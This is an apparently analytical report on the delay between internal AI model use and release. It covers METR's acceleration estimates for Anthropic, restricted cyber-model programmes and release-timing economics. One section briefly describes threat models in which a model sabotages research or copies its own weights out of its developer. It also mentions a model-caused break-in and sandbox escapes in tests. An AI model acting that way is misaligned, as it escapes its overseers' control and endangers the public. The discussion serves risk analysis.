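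METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, but was very unsure of this number and thought other causes had contributed substantially in late 2025. On the simplest reading of the estimate, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without the added help from AI. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the causes. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

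### Twelve times as productive

Anthropic's employees reported much larger gains. In informal polls on Slack, users of the most capable internal model said in October that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double the figure staff had given for Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. People had voted with emoji and put little thought into it, and speeding up one person's work does not speed up the whole company by the same factor. For example, a researcher may set up an experiment in an afternoon and then wait a week for the computing power to run it.

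In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and for how it worded and framed its questions. It also cited its own research on how badly people judge AI's effect on their work. In a 2025 trial, Becker and colleagues at METR gave 16 experienced software developers 246 tasks and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Afterwards the developers thought AI had cut their working time by 20%, but it had increased it by 19%, according to the abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. The trial used tools from early 2025, so it doesn't show whether current models help, but it does show that people can be wrong about whether a tool speeds them up or slows them down.

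Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), of METR, calculated from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. His calculation assumes that each line of code is as useful and as concise as it was before 2025. This is a big assumption because AI models can easily produce long code, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

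Under the LessWrong formula, the two Slack figures give a disadvantage of 2, because a customer with Mythos 5 would have half the uplift of an employee with the best internal model. If employees exaggerated by the same factor both times, the ratio would still be right. But they may have exaggerated more about the newer model, and there is no way to check this from the polls. Based on METR's estimate for the whole company, which is firmer, current uplift is probably around 2, so the gap in research speed is real but still modest.

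### What Anthropic removed from the report

METR submitted about 100 pages to Anthropic, which had the right to redact any non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including, according to Mowshowitz, the analysis of what might slow further progress. METR could freely state its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. The evaluators wrote that readers have to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

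Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) printed in full, he defended the redactions by arguing that the details of what drives the speedup are commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would add to the risks that METR worries about.

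This is a reasonable argument for hiding a training method. It is a weaker argument for hiding a summary figure, because a rival would learn almost nothing useful from being told that AI had sped up Anthropic's research by a factor of "about 2". Anthropic had already been selective in disclosing that figure. In its public risk report in August, it wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the overall figure might plausibly be above 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report.

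METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In November, Ajeya Cotra of METR read the assessment and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* as suggesting that the company had already crossed the policy's "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

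The public learned of this dispute almost four months after the date it concerned, and by then Anthropic had finished training at least two more models. For outsiders who want to judge the risk, the delay in information may matter more than the delay in access, since they can't ask for safeguards on a model they don't know about. METR's assessment shortened the delay in information, and it happened because Anthropic agreed to it. McCandlish said the company had started the process earlier in the year, separately from its embedded evaluator programme.

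### Risks that begin before release

A long period of internal use also affects people who never wanted access to the model. In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued that testing a model just before its release comes too late for some of the most serious risks, because a powerful model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. Pre-release testing works for cars and toys because they mainly endanger the people who buy them.

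METR described three ways a model could cause harm before its public release. Thieves could steal the weights. Employees could misuse the model for ideological reasons or for gain, with few people in a position to notice. The model could also pursue goals that nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying its own weights out of the company's computers. Testing a model just before release can't prevent harm in the months when staff were already using it.

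The risk of theft is harder to end than the others. A developer can stop internal misuse by no longer using the model internally, and can cut off customers by withdrawing it from sale, but someone can steal the weights at any time after training, even if nobody is using the model. For this reason, METR wanted developers to improve their security before training more powerful models, and to forecast what those models would be able to do. It also wanted tests for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, monitoring of that use, and stronger protection for whistleblowers. It wanted to keep testing before release, which it considered probably necessary but not enough.

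In early 2025, the danger from a model's own actions was mostly a prediction. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 was an actual case of it. OpenAI's safety review before internal deployment is close to what METR had recommended. The evidence for the other two risks, theft and deliberate misuse by staff, is weaker because the 2026 incidents came from models acting on their own.

Early release can still be dangerous, despite METR's argument. A developer that released every model the day it finished training would have no release lag, but it would also give everyone access to any dangerous capabilities. The people who want a smaller access gap mostly don't ask for this. The LessWrong post proposes access for a limited set of organisations, and one commenter there favoured closing models to the public while keeping them open to safety groups. METR asked mainly for information. It acknowledged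 that a company need not publish everything about its models, and that secrecy about a capability can offer some protection. A developer can tell outsiders that a model exists, what it can do and who is using it long before giving them access.

### Whether the need for revenue closes the gap

Frontier developers make much of their money by selling access to models, so one commenter on the LessWrong post doubted that they would stop releasing their best ones. The commenter didn't see how developers could keep revenue growing exponentially without better products. They might one day earn money from their models in other ways, but to the commenter that seemed a long way off.

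The author replied that a developer might get by with Mythos-level models for some time, because many businesses had yet to adopt them. It could raise capital by privately showing investors its unreleased models, or the government could fund it. It could also move into other lines of business, as Google did beyond search and Amazon beyond books. The author counts a release as wide only if practically anyone can buy the model. If Anthropic offered its next model to a drug company under a special contract, it would earn money from the model while nearly all outside researchers still had no access.

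Another reply described a less drastic route. A developer could keep its largest new model to itself and continue to improve the ones it sells through more fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and distillation from the hidden model. Customers would see better and cheaper products every few months, so they would have little reason to complain and might not know how far behind they were.

The releases of 2026 partly support the commenter's doubt. Within two months, for instance, OpenAI replaced GPT-6.1 Astra with a model it was willing to sell. But the need for revenue only obliges a developer to sell something better than what its customers have now and what its rivals offer. A company with a stronger unreleased model can do that while staying six months ahead of its own products. The objection is therefore a good reason to doubt that developers will withhold models permanently, but a much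 weaker reason to expect short delays between internal use and release.

A commenter also suggested that a developer could rely on METR's forecasts of its acceleration to show its progress to the world without releasing the models. A few months later, in the month Anthropic planned to go public, METR published an assessment that the company's unreleased models were improving about twice as fast as before. METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models, and nothing suggests that it wrote the report to help the share sale. But investors could now read an independent account of progress they had no other way to see, without Anthropic having to release any of the three models.

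## Limited release: which organisations get a model first

Developers sometimes give selected outside organisations a model well before the public gets it. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did this with their strongest cybersecurity models. Most of the organisations were defenders, meaning they write, run or protect software that attackers might target.

### The case for a head start

A model that can find vulnerabilities (flaws that let an attacker misuse software) can help both the software's owner and attackers. Once the owner has written a patch (a correction to the code) and users have installed it, attackers can no longer exploit that flaw, even with an equally good model. Defenders who get the model a few months early can therefore remove flaws that attackers would otherwise have found. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) calls this period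 an "adaptation window" for Google's partners.

Anthropic made a similar argument when it announced Claude Mythos Preview. It expected such abilities to spread soon, possibly to people who would not use them safely. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, thought the caution was justified, though he noted that calling a model too dangerous to release is also good publicity. He quoted an Anthropic experiment on flaws in the Firefox browser, in which Claude Opus 4.6 produced working exploits (programs that use a flaw to attack) only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. He also checked one of Anthropic's examples, a 27-year-old bug in the operating system OpenBSD, and found a patch dated 25 March, two weeks before the announcement.

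A head start for defenders works only if attackers don't get an equally capable model in the meantime and defenders repair flaws about as fast as they find them. Users must also install patches quickly, because attackers can study a patch to find the flaw it fixes. In May the analyst firm Gartner warned that the time between patch and exploit had collapsed, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*.

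### How tightly to restrict access

Differential access means shaping access to a model so that defenders gain more from it than attackers do. It has three levels, and the choice between them depends on how dangerous the model is, how securely a defender can handle it, and how many people rely on that defender.

The loosest level, "promote access", suits models with modest cyber abilities, such as those no better than models anyone can already download. Many defenders lack the money or skills to use a new tool, so the developer may need to offer them early access, financial help or support from a service provider. The developer should also watch for misuse.

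Under "manage access", the developer controls who can use which abilities. It has to check customers' identities, give different users different permissions and monitor what they do. It may favour defenders whose work protects others, such as software suppliers and security firms. This is expensive to run and slows adoption.

"Deny by default" is for the most dangerous models, such as those that could give many attackers the abilities of a state. The developer admits only a few defenders, vets them thoroughly and monitors them continuously. In the extreme case, only the developer and governments have access. The developer should still try to help other defenders, for example by letting researchers work in a supervised environment or by releasing a weaker tool.

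Hospitals and water companies are hard to place in this scheme because many people depend on them, but they often lack the staff to handle a dangerous model securely. A developer or government can instead run the model for them and report the findings. Keeping defenders out is also risky, because attackers may steal a model or adapt one whose weights are public.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's programme initially gave access only to selected organisations. The launch partners on 7 April 2026 included Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Google, JPMorganChase and Nvidia (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*). Roughly 40 further organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, which they could use to scan their own systems and open-source code. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations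 to open-source security organisations.

On 2 June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, adding sectors such as power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet security requirements before getting the model. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company said a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

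This criterion favours suppliers whose code many others use. A regional hospital would probably not qualify and would have to rely on its suppliers qualifying. Anthropic did not explain how it chose among the organisations that met the criterion, and it acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was due to get access but was still negotiating terms in June, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic scales Project Glasswing to 150 partners across 15 countries*.

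Anthropic's agreements with the first partners included confidentiality terms at the partners' request. In May, Anthropic loosened these terms so that partners could share their findings with other companies, governments and the press. The change matters for shared software, because an organisation outside the programme can't protect itself against a flaw it doesn't know about.

By late May the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities* reported that Cloudflare, which carries much of the internet's traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Mozilla's figure is more useful than Cloudflare's because it counts repairs.

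Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. It identified 23,019 issues and classed 6,202 of them as high or critical severity, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic and six outside security firms then assessed 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 90.6% to be real flaws, but confirmed only 62.4% as high or critical.

### One model sold as two products

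On 2 June, Anthropic said that it had not yet developed safeguards strong and precise enough for the general release of Mythos-level abilities. A week later it worked around this by releasing the model in two versions, Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5. Fable 5's filters were imprecise and could deny the stronger model's help to a programmer checking her own code as well as to an attacker. But Anthropic could now sell the model for other work without ending the defenders' head start.

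Anthropic has kept this arrangement, apart from the interruption caused by a US export control order in June. In November it released Mythos 5.2, which it said was better at finding vulnerabilities and less likely to escape from sandboxes in controlled tests (Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). PYMNTS reported that Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent ranking of models, that month. The public could therefore buy the model with the highest general score, but still needed approval to use Anthropic's strongest cyber product.

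Anthropic also has a Cyber Verification Program, which lets approved security professionals use its models with fewer restrictions. In June it planned to expand the programme and give many more organisations Mythos-class abilities for specific defensive tasks. This would be a move from denying access by default towards managing it.

Fable 5's filters also cover biology and chemistry, so vaccine researchers have as much reason as security engineers to want a less restricted version. But the argument for a head start is weaker in biology, because a few months of early access would remove much less of the danger. Maintainers who fixed serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took about two weeks on average, whereas developing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer. Trusted access can still help biologists do useful work, but the developer has to justify that access mainly by how well it vets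 them.

### OpenAI and Google

In December 2025, OpenAI announced plans for a system that would let only known groups use its latest models for security work, according to ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use*. OpenAI launched its Daybreak programme in May 2026, with a Blue tier for defenders and a Red tier for advanced work such as authorised attacks on a customer's systems. GPT-6 Astra went on general sale in September with restrictions on harmful cyber requests. In November, OpenAI released the specialised GPT-6 Cyber, first to selected Red customers.

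OpenAI required extra identity and account security for GPT-6 Cyber, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). The model also checks in with OpenAI more often when a request involves high-risk behaviour. These controls apply after a customer gets access, so OpenAI does not rely entirely on judging applicants correctly.

Google opened its Fairwind Program on 2 September with more than 650 partners and a smaller specialised model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber. It gave priority to governments, operators of critical infrastructure and major technology platforms. When Google announced its flagship model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, only selected Fairwind partners could use it, and the company gave no date for a public release (Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*). Google planned to use early testers' feedback to strengthen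 the safeguards before that release, according to BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks*.

Paying customers got Argon about two weeks later. CNA's *Google launches flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon for developers, businesses* reported that Google opened Fairwind to hundreds of additional partners at the same time, and that these defenders get a version without the cyber guardrails. An ordinary customer therefore has to pass vetting to get the model's full cyber abilities.

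According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, the company checks an applicant's security history and record of ethical conduct. Members may give access only to their internal security teams, must track its use, and may not share or resell it. Organisations apply through their Google Cloud account team, so those that use another cloud provider apparently have to become Google Cloud customers first. TecnoAndroid's *Google Fairwind Program*, an Italian commentary, objects that Google has no duty to explain a refusal and that rejected applicants can't appeal.

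| Programme | Entry test | Waiting time | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Project Glasswing | An attack on the applicant's code could be catastrophic, and the applicant meets security requirements | No deadline in the June announcement, which came eight weeks after launch | None in the June announcement |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber | Approval for Daybreak Red, with extra identity and account security | "Coming weeks" for approved customers outside the first group | None in the launch coverage |
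| Google's Fairwind Program | Background checks, strong login security and limits on which staff may use the model | A reply "as soon as we can" | None, according to TecnoAndroid |

### Whether the head start works

The first Glasswing partners had Mythos-class abilities for only a short time before general release. Fable 5 went on sale 63 days after the launch and a week after Anthropic announced the second group. But the cyber restrictions on Fable 5 preserved much of the partners' advantage.

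Rivals took longer. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity, came out almost five months after Glasswing began. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, which meant December at the earliest. OpenAI may have reached that level sooner, but its own rating doesn't show how Astra compares with Mythos Preview at finding flaws.

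Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all restricted cyber use in the versions they sold to the public, so attackers could not buy an equally capable model without those restrictions. But attackers can also use open-weight models with their guardrails removed. According to The Vanguard USA, some security researchers say the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use such models. Even if an open-weight model is less capable, it may be more useful to an attacker than a stronger one that refuses to help.

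The evidence on repairs is discouraging, at least for open-source software. Anthropic publishes a ledger of its findings in open-source projects. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) reported that the ledger listed 26,153 findings shortly after Astra's release, of which 202 had been fixed. By 2 November it listed 37,966 findings and 217 fixes, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The ledger had therefore grown by almost 12,000 findings in about two months, but only 15 fixes.

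The fix rate of about 0.6% (217 fixes for 37,966 findings) makes the programme look worse than it is, because most of the findings are candidates that nobody has checked. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that by 8 October Anthropic had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. Excluding duplicates and withdrawn findings, the public part of the ledger contained 5,276 flaws, of which about 4% had been fixed. VulnCheck, a firm that sells vulnerability data, also traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger.

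The ledger also excludes fixes partners make to their own code. Mozilla made 271 fixes in one version of Firefox, more than the ledger's entire total, and most partners' totals are not public. The head start has probably worked better at companies with paid security teams than in open-source projects that depend on a few maintainers.

Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, said in April that many AI-assisted reports were "really good" but took hours of his day. By November he had received 45 reports from Anthropic and analysed 34. He rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six, all of low severity. By then Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for everything in bulk. Sending reports unverified gets findings out sooner, but it leaves the checking to maintainers who already had too much to do.

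Attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 vulnerabilities that VulnCheck traced. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. It could also mean that defenders fixed the flaws in time, or that attackers did not yet have the tools to exploit them.

Even a successful round of repairs may not keep software secure for long. Months after Mozilla's 271 fixes, OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity vulnerabilities in Firefox. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reported that they also developed exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, including 588 that were previously unknown. The Linux search reportedly cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per vulnerability, which many criminal groups could afford if they had the model. These results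 suggest that defenders will need a new head start with each stronger model, although Anthropic hopes for a "permanent advantage for defenders".

OpenAI sent proposed patches with 304 critical Linux findings, which should save the maintainers some work, but somebody still has to test and install them. In Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries* (2026), Jim Sherlock of the security firm ProCircular warned companies to expect security advisories faster than their update schedules could handle. So far, people to check and repair code seem scarcer than access to models. At launch, Anthropic committed up to 25 times as much in usage credits as in donations to open-source security, and the credits mainly pay for more searching.

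### Who should choose the first users

Developers alone decide which organisations get early access. Their choices affect people who have no dealings with them, such as the patients of a hospital left with older tools or the customers of a partner's competitor. TecnoAndroid points out that the EU's AI Act regulates AI systems by risk but has no rules on who should get defensive tools. Developers also have commercial interests in these decisions. Anthropic, for example, sells a product that scans code for vulnerabilities, and The Decoder notes that the company is in effect selling protection against the threat it publicises through Glasswing.

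Aspen Digital has published a proposal by four Comcast employees for "Responsible Advanced Access". It is modelled on coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which a researcher reports a flaw privately and gives the software's maker time to fix it before publishing. In the early years, some researchers published flaws at once, and companies often treated researchers as attackers or, in some cases, denied the flaws. From the late 1980s, coordination centres, and later international standards, gave both sides predictable rules.

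The paper warns of three dangers in letting individual developers decide who gets early access. No company knows all the technology that critical infrastructure depends on, so whole sectors may go unprotected. Organisations that don't get access can't tell whether they were left out because of risk, relevance or connections, and they may lose business to those that do. Developers may also release capabilities faster than defenders can absorb them, and the Glasswing backlog is good evidence for this third danger.

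Under the proposal, a public framework would have to answer five questions:

- Who is eligible, and how can they apply?
- What must participants do in return, for example in handling the model securely and sharing what they learn?
- In what order do organisations get access?
- Who brings the parties together?
- Who defines the rules, including the penalties for misuse?

Anthropic's selection criterion partly answers the first question, and Google's terms cover much of the second. The last two questions matter most for the criticism that developers have too much control, because a company could publish clear rules and still write all of them itself. The paper suggests that existing US bodies, such as sector councils and groups convened by the standards institute NIST, could coordinate access without a new licensing system, but it doesn't explain what would happen if a developer rejected their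 advice. Comcast also has a stake in the outcome, because the communications networks it runs would have a strong claim to early access.

Limited release resembles vulnerability disclosure only in part. Someone who finds a software flaw usually knows whom to tell, and a deadline, typically 90 days, pressures the maker to act. A developer with a new model has to choose among thousands of possible recipients, and no comparable deadline forces it to admit the next group. A public framework could set one, but admitting more organisations would also produce more vulnerability reports for the same maintainers. The authors recognise that faster discovery of flaws raises costs for infrastructure operators. They note that governments have sometimes paid for repairs under vulnerability disclosure, and they expect early access to need similar support.

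## How release timing affects competition between firms

When a developer releases a model affects both its competitive position and public safety. A company that waits can improve its model and safeguards, but a rival may reach customers first. The release date also affects the many firms that sell products built on models they don't own.

### Why developers release early

Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, describes the pressure to release early as a game between two firms. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and its author calls it "preliminary and incomplete". In the game, both firms start developing their own models at the same time, and each chooses when to release. The models improve with time, quickly at first and then more slowly, and a better model does less harm to the public. The firm that releases first gets a larger share of the market,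 because customers build on its product and dislike switching.

A firm that releases at time t earns

e^(−rt) × v(q(t)) × s

Here q(t) is the model's quality at time t, v is its value to customers, s is the firm's market share, and r is the rate at which later income loses value. A firm without a rival would wait until further improvement was no longer worth the delay in income, but a rival makes waiting that long risky. If both firms plan to release in June, either can gain by moving to late May, which gives the other a reason to move to mid-May. They stop moving their releases earlier when releasing a poor model first earns no more than releasing a good one second.

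Qi gives a numerical example, with arbitrary units of time and numbers that don't come from data on real companies, in which the first firm to release gets 70% of the market. Two competing firms release at 0.38, a single firm would release at 2.40, and the best date for society is 2.64. The single firm ignores harm to the public just as the competing firms do, so competition accounts for about nine-tenths of the gap between 0.38 and 2.64.

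The result depends heavily on the advantage of going first. If the leader got 55% of the market instead of 70%, the release would move from 0.38 to about 1.05 under the same equations. Adding a third firm to the original example would bring the release forward to about 0.17. Qi calls this a "concentration paradox", because competition authorities usually want more firms in a market, but here each new firm makes releases earlier and less safe.

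A simpler example, with invented numbers, separates the two reasons for releasing too early. Suppose a firm has already delayed a model by t months. One more month would add 12 − 2t to the product's net value and avoid 10 − t of harm to other people. The firm would also lose 6, because a rival might release first.

| Who chooses the date | Waits until | Release |
|---|---|---|
| A firm that ignores the harm | 12 − 2t = 6 | 3 months |
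| A firm that bears all the harm | (12 − 2t) + (10 − t) = 6 | 5.3 months |
| A firm that ignores the harm but has no rival | 12 − 2t = 0 | 6 months |
| Society | (12 − 2t) + (10 − t) = 0 | 7.3 months |

The 6 does not appear in society's calculation because any customers one firm loses by coming second go to the other. Even a firm that paid for all the harm it caused would therefore release two months too early. Releasing at 3 months instead of 7.3 leaves society worse off by about 28 in total. Making the firm pay for the harm would recover about 22 of that loss, and removing the rival would recover about 25.

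### How well the race model fits

The preprint's least realistic assumption is that better models do less harm. Frontier models can become more useful and more dangerous at the same time, as Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra did. Extra months of development make a model safer only if the developer uses them for safety work.

Qi's mathematics also does not support the prediction that rivals' releases will cluster. Qi has both firms releasing at 0.38, but in the example a firm that matched its rival at that time would earn about 0.15, while one that waited until 2.40 and accepted the smaller share would earn about 0.21. One firm would therefore release early and the other would wait.

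A second problem is that the preprint's most striking claim, that compulsory waiting periods backfire, doesn't follow from its equations. Qi considers a rule that makes firms wait for a fixed time after declaring a model finished, without changing it in the meantime, and concludes that firms would declare their models finished earlier and the public would get worse ones. But a fixed wait reduces the payoffs from releasing first and second by the same proportion, so it doesn't change when firms want to stop developing. The public would get the same models later. Qi's argument for minimum quality standards is stronger, since a firm gains nothing by rushing if it can't release a model until the model meets the standard.

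Real releases cluster, regardless of what the model predicts. Qi points to November 2025, when xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released frontier models "within six days", although the dates listed in the preprint run from 12 to 24 November. In November 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on the 9th, Google released three Gemini 4 models between the 10th and the 18th, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on the 17th. TecAdmin lists Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at the same price, $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Each was priced 20% lower than its predecessor.

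These companies clearly compete closely, but clustered release dates are weak evidence that they rush. OpenAI's November date resulted partly from its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Developers may also finish models at similar times because they buy the same new chips. More direct evidence comes from December 2025, when OpenAI's Sam Altman declared a "Code Red" after Google's Gemini 3 overtook ChatGPT on major benchmarks. According to Qi, Altman moved resources from planned products to speed up the next release. The preprint also reports, citing unnamed industry sources, that employees asked for delays and did not get them.

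### Why a developer may hold a model back

A developer can also gain by keeping a strong model to itself. Its researchers can use the model to build the next one, and METR's work suggests that this was already speeding up progress at Anthropic. Keeping the model private also leaves more computing power for research, because chips that are answering customers' requests can't run experiments. Demand can grow faster than a company plans for. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May 2026 that the company had planned for tenfold growth and had seen "something more like 80x growth in revenue and usage", according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*.

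Holding a model back also keeps it from rivals, who could otherwise use it to write code or train their own models on its answers. A developer can instead sell to everyone except its rivals. In January 2026, Anthropic barred developers at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, from using Claude, according to The Pragmatic Engineer. A determined rival may still get access through ordinary accounts, or through another company's product that runs on the model. Keeping the model off the market prevents this more reliably, but the developer gives up all sales of it.

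In the invented example, the benefit of exclusive use can outweigh the risk of coming second. Let b be the value of a month of exclusive use to the firm that ignores the harm. The firm then waits until 12 − 2t + b = 6, so t = 3 + b/2. If b is 6, the benefit exactly offsets the risk, and the firm waits 6 months, as if it had no rival. If b is 10, it waits 8 months, which is longer than the 7.3 months that are best for society if the firm's gain from exclusive use comes entirely at its rivals' expense.

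A developer faces the most pressure to release when its rivals are about equally advanced, customers tend to stay with their first supplier, and it needs the revenue. It is more likely to wait when it has a long lead, its own staff gain a lot from the model, chips are scarce, and customers are content with what they already have. Qi likewise expects a firm that makes a large improvement to delay longer than one that makes a small one.

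Mythos Preview fits this prediction, since Anthropic had a clear lead in cyber abilities and kept the model from the public. The company gave safety as its reason, but it also had a commercial reason to wait, and it is unclear from the delay alone which mattered more. GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to explain with the race model, because OpenAI gave up a planned launch while its rivals were close. But OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on sale, so the delay put only an upgrade at risk.

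### Windsurf and Cursor

A company that builds on another firm's model can lose access because of events in its supplier's market. Windsurf makes an AI coding tool. In June 2025, days after reports that OpenAI would buy Windsurf for $3 billion, Anthropic cut off nearly all of Windsurf's direct access to the Claude 3.5 and 3.7 models. Windsurf said in its announcement, now published as Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), that it had less than a week's notice and had been willing to keep paying.

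Windsurf could buy some capacity from other suppliers, but not enough. It stopped offering the affected models directly to free users, who now had to supply their own API keys (credentials for buying access from Anthropic). It also cut its price for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter to encourage users to switch.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said the company cut Windsurf's access to Claude mainly because OpenAI was reportedly buying Windsurf. "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI," he said, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). He also mentioned limited computing power. The Decoder noted that Windsurf competed with Anthropic's own coding tool, Claude Code, and that Anthropic may have wanted to keep Claude's output away from OpenAI.

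OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf fell through that July, and Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, bought the company instead. By 16 July all of Windsurf's paying users had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4. Windsurf had lost its supply for about six weeks because of OpenAI's planned purchase.

Cursor, another coding tool, had more warning. SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor with its models and proposed a cut-off date of 12 November. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI said its contract allowed it to cancel within a limited time after a change of ownership, and that it had given the maximum notice. OpenAI did not trust SpaceX to follow its terms of service. It said Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after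 Musk bought it, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms.

OpenAI also had a commercial interest in withdrawing from Cursor. IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argued that the decision turned model access into "a competitive instrument" and strengthened Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool. But OpenAI had limited power over Cursor because Cursor could already offer its users SpaceX's Grok 4.5.

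OpenAI never cut off Cursor's access. On 12 November, it extended that access without setting a new end date (Clubic, *OpenAI fait volte-face*). On 2 December, the two companies announced a new agreement covering the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. SpaceX had just renamed the tool Grok Build (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). OpenAI said the agreement included stronger protections on the use of its models and their output. Neither company published the financial terms (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*).

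OpenAI has not explained why it changed its mind. Clubic repeats guesses from TechCrunch, including that OpenAI wanted more revenue before its stock market listing and that SpaceX hoped to rent it data centres. The companies say technical progress made the deal possible, but without details outsiders can't tell whether the new protections solve the problem OpenAI described in August.

Cursor's users kept the older models throughout, so they mainly lost access to new ones. OpenAI notified Cursor that it would supply no future models, then released GPT-6 Astra six days later. Unless OpenAI made an exception, Cursor had to wait 90 days to include the model in its own service, while its competitors could sell it. Cursor's customers, like Windsurf's, could still use their own API keys, but they then paid OpenAI's standard prices instead of getting the model through their Cursor plan.

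### The head start for favoured partners

A developer can also favour some partners by giving them a new model at launch, without reducing the access that others already have. When Anthropic launched Claude 4 in May 2025, Windsurf did not get direct access on the first day. Cursor, Devin and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot "seemed to have direct access", according to The American Bazaar (2025). Programmers who wanted to try the new model in a coding tool therefore had a reason to choose one of Windsurf's competitors.

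Programmers can switch coding tools fairly easily, so some of those customers may come back once every tool has the model. A partner keeps more of its advantage if it uses the early weeks to learn where the model fails, adapt its product and sign long contracts. The advantage can also recur. If a developer releases a new model every three months and always gives the same partner access a month early, that partner has a better model than its competitors for a third of the time, even if they catch up immediately after each release.

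Early access can also give firms outside coding a competitive advantage. A bank in Project Glasswing could look for flaws in its systems with a model that other banks could not buy. That may be good for security, but it also gives the bank a selling point. There is little public evidence on how much business firms gain from such head starts, and the report about Claude 4 gives no sales figures.

Qi expects competition to shorten these periods of limited access. While only a few customers have a model, its developer gives up sales to everyone else, and it gives up more when the first product on the market can keep its customers. A developer that feels secure in its lead can keep access limited for longer, which gives its partners a longer head start.

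### How long exclusivity can last

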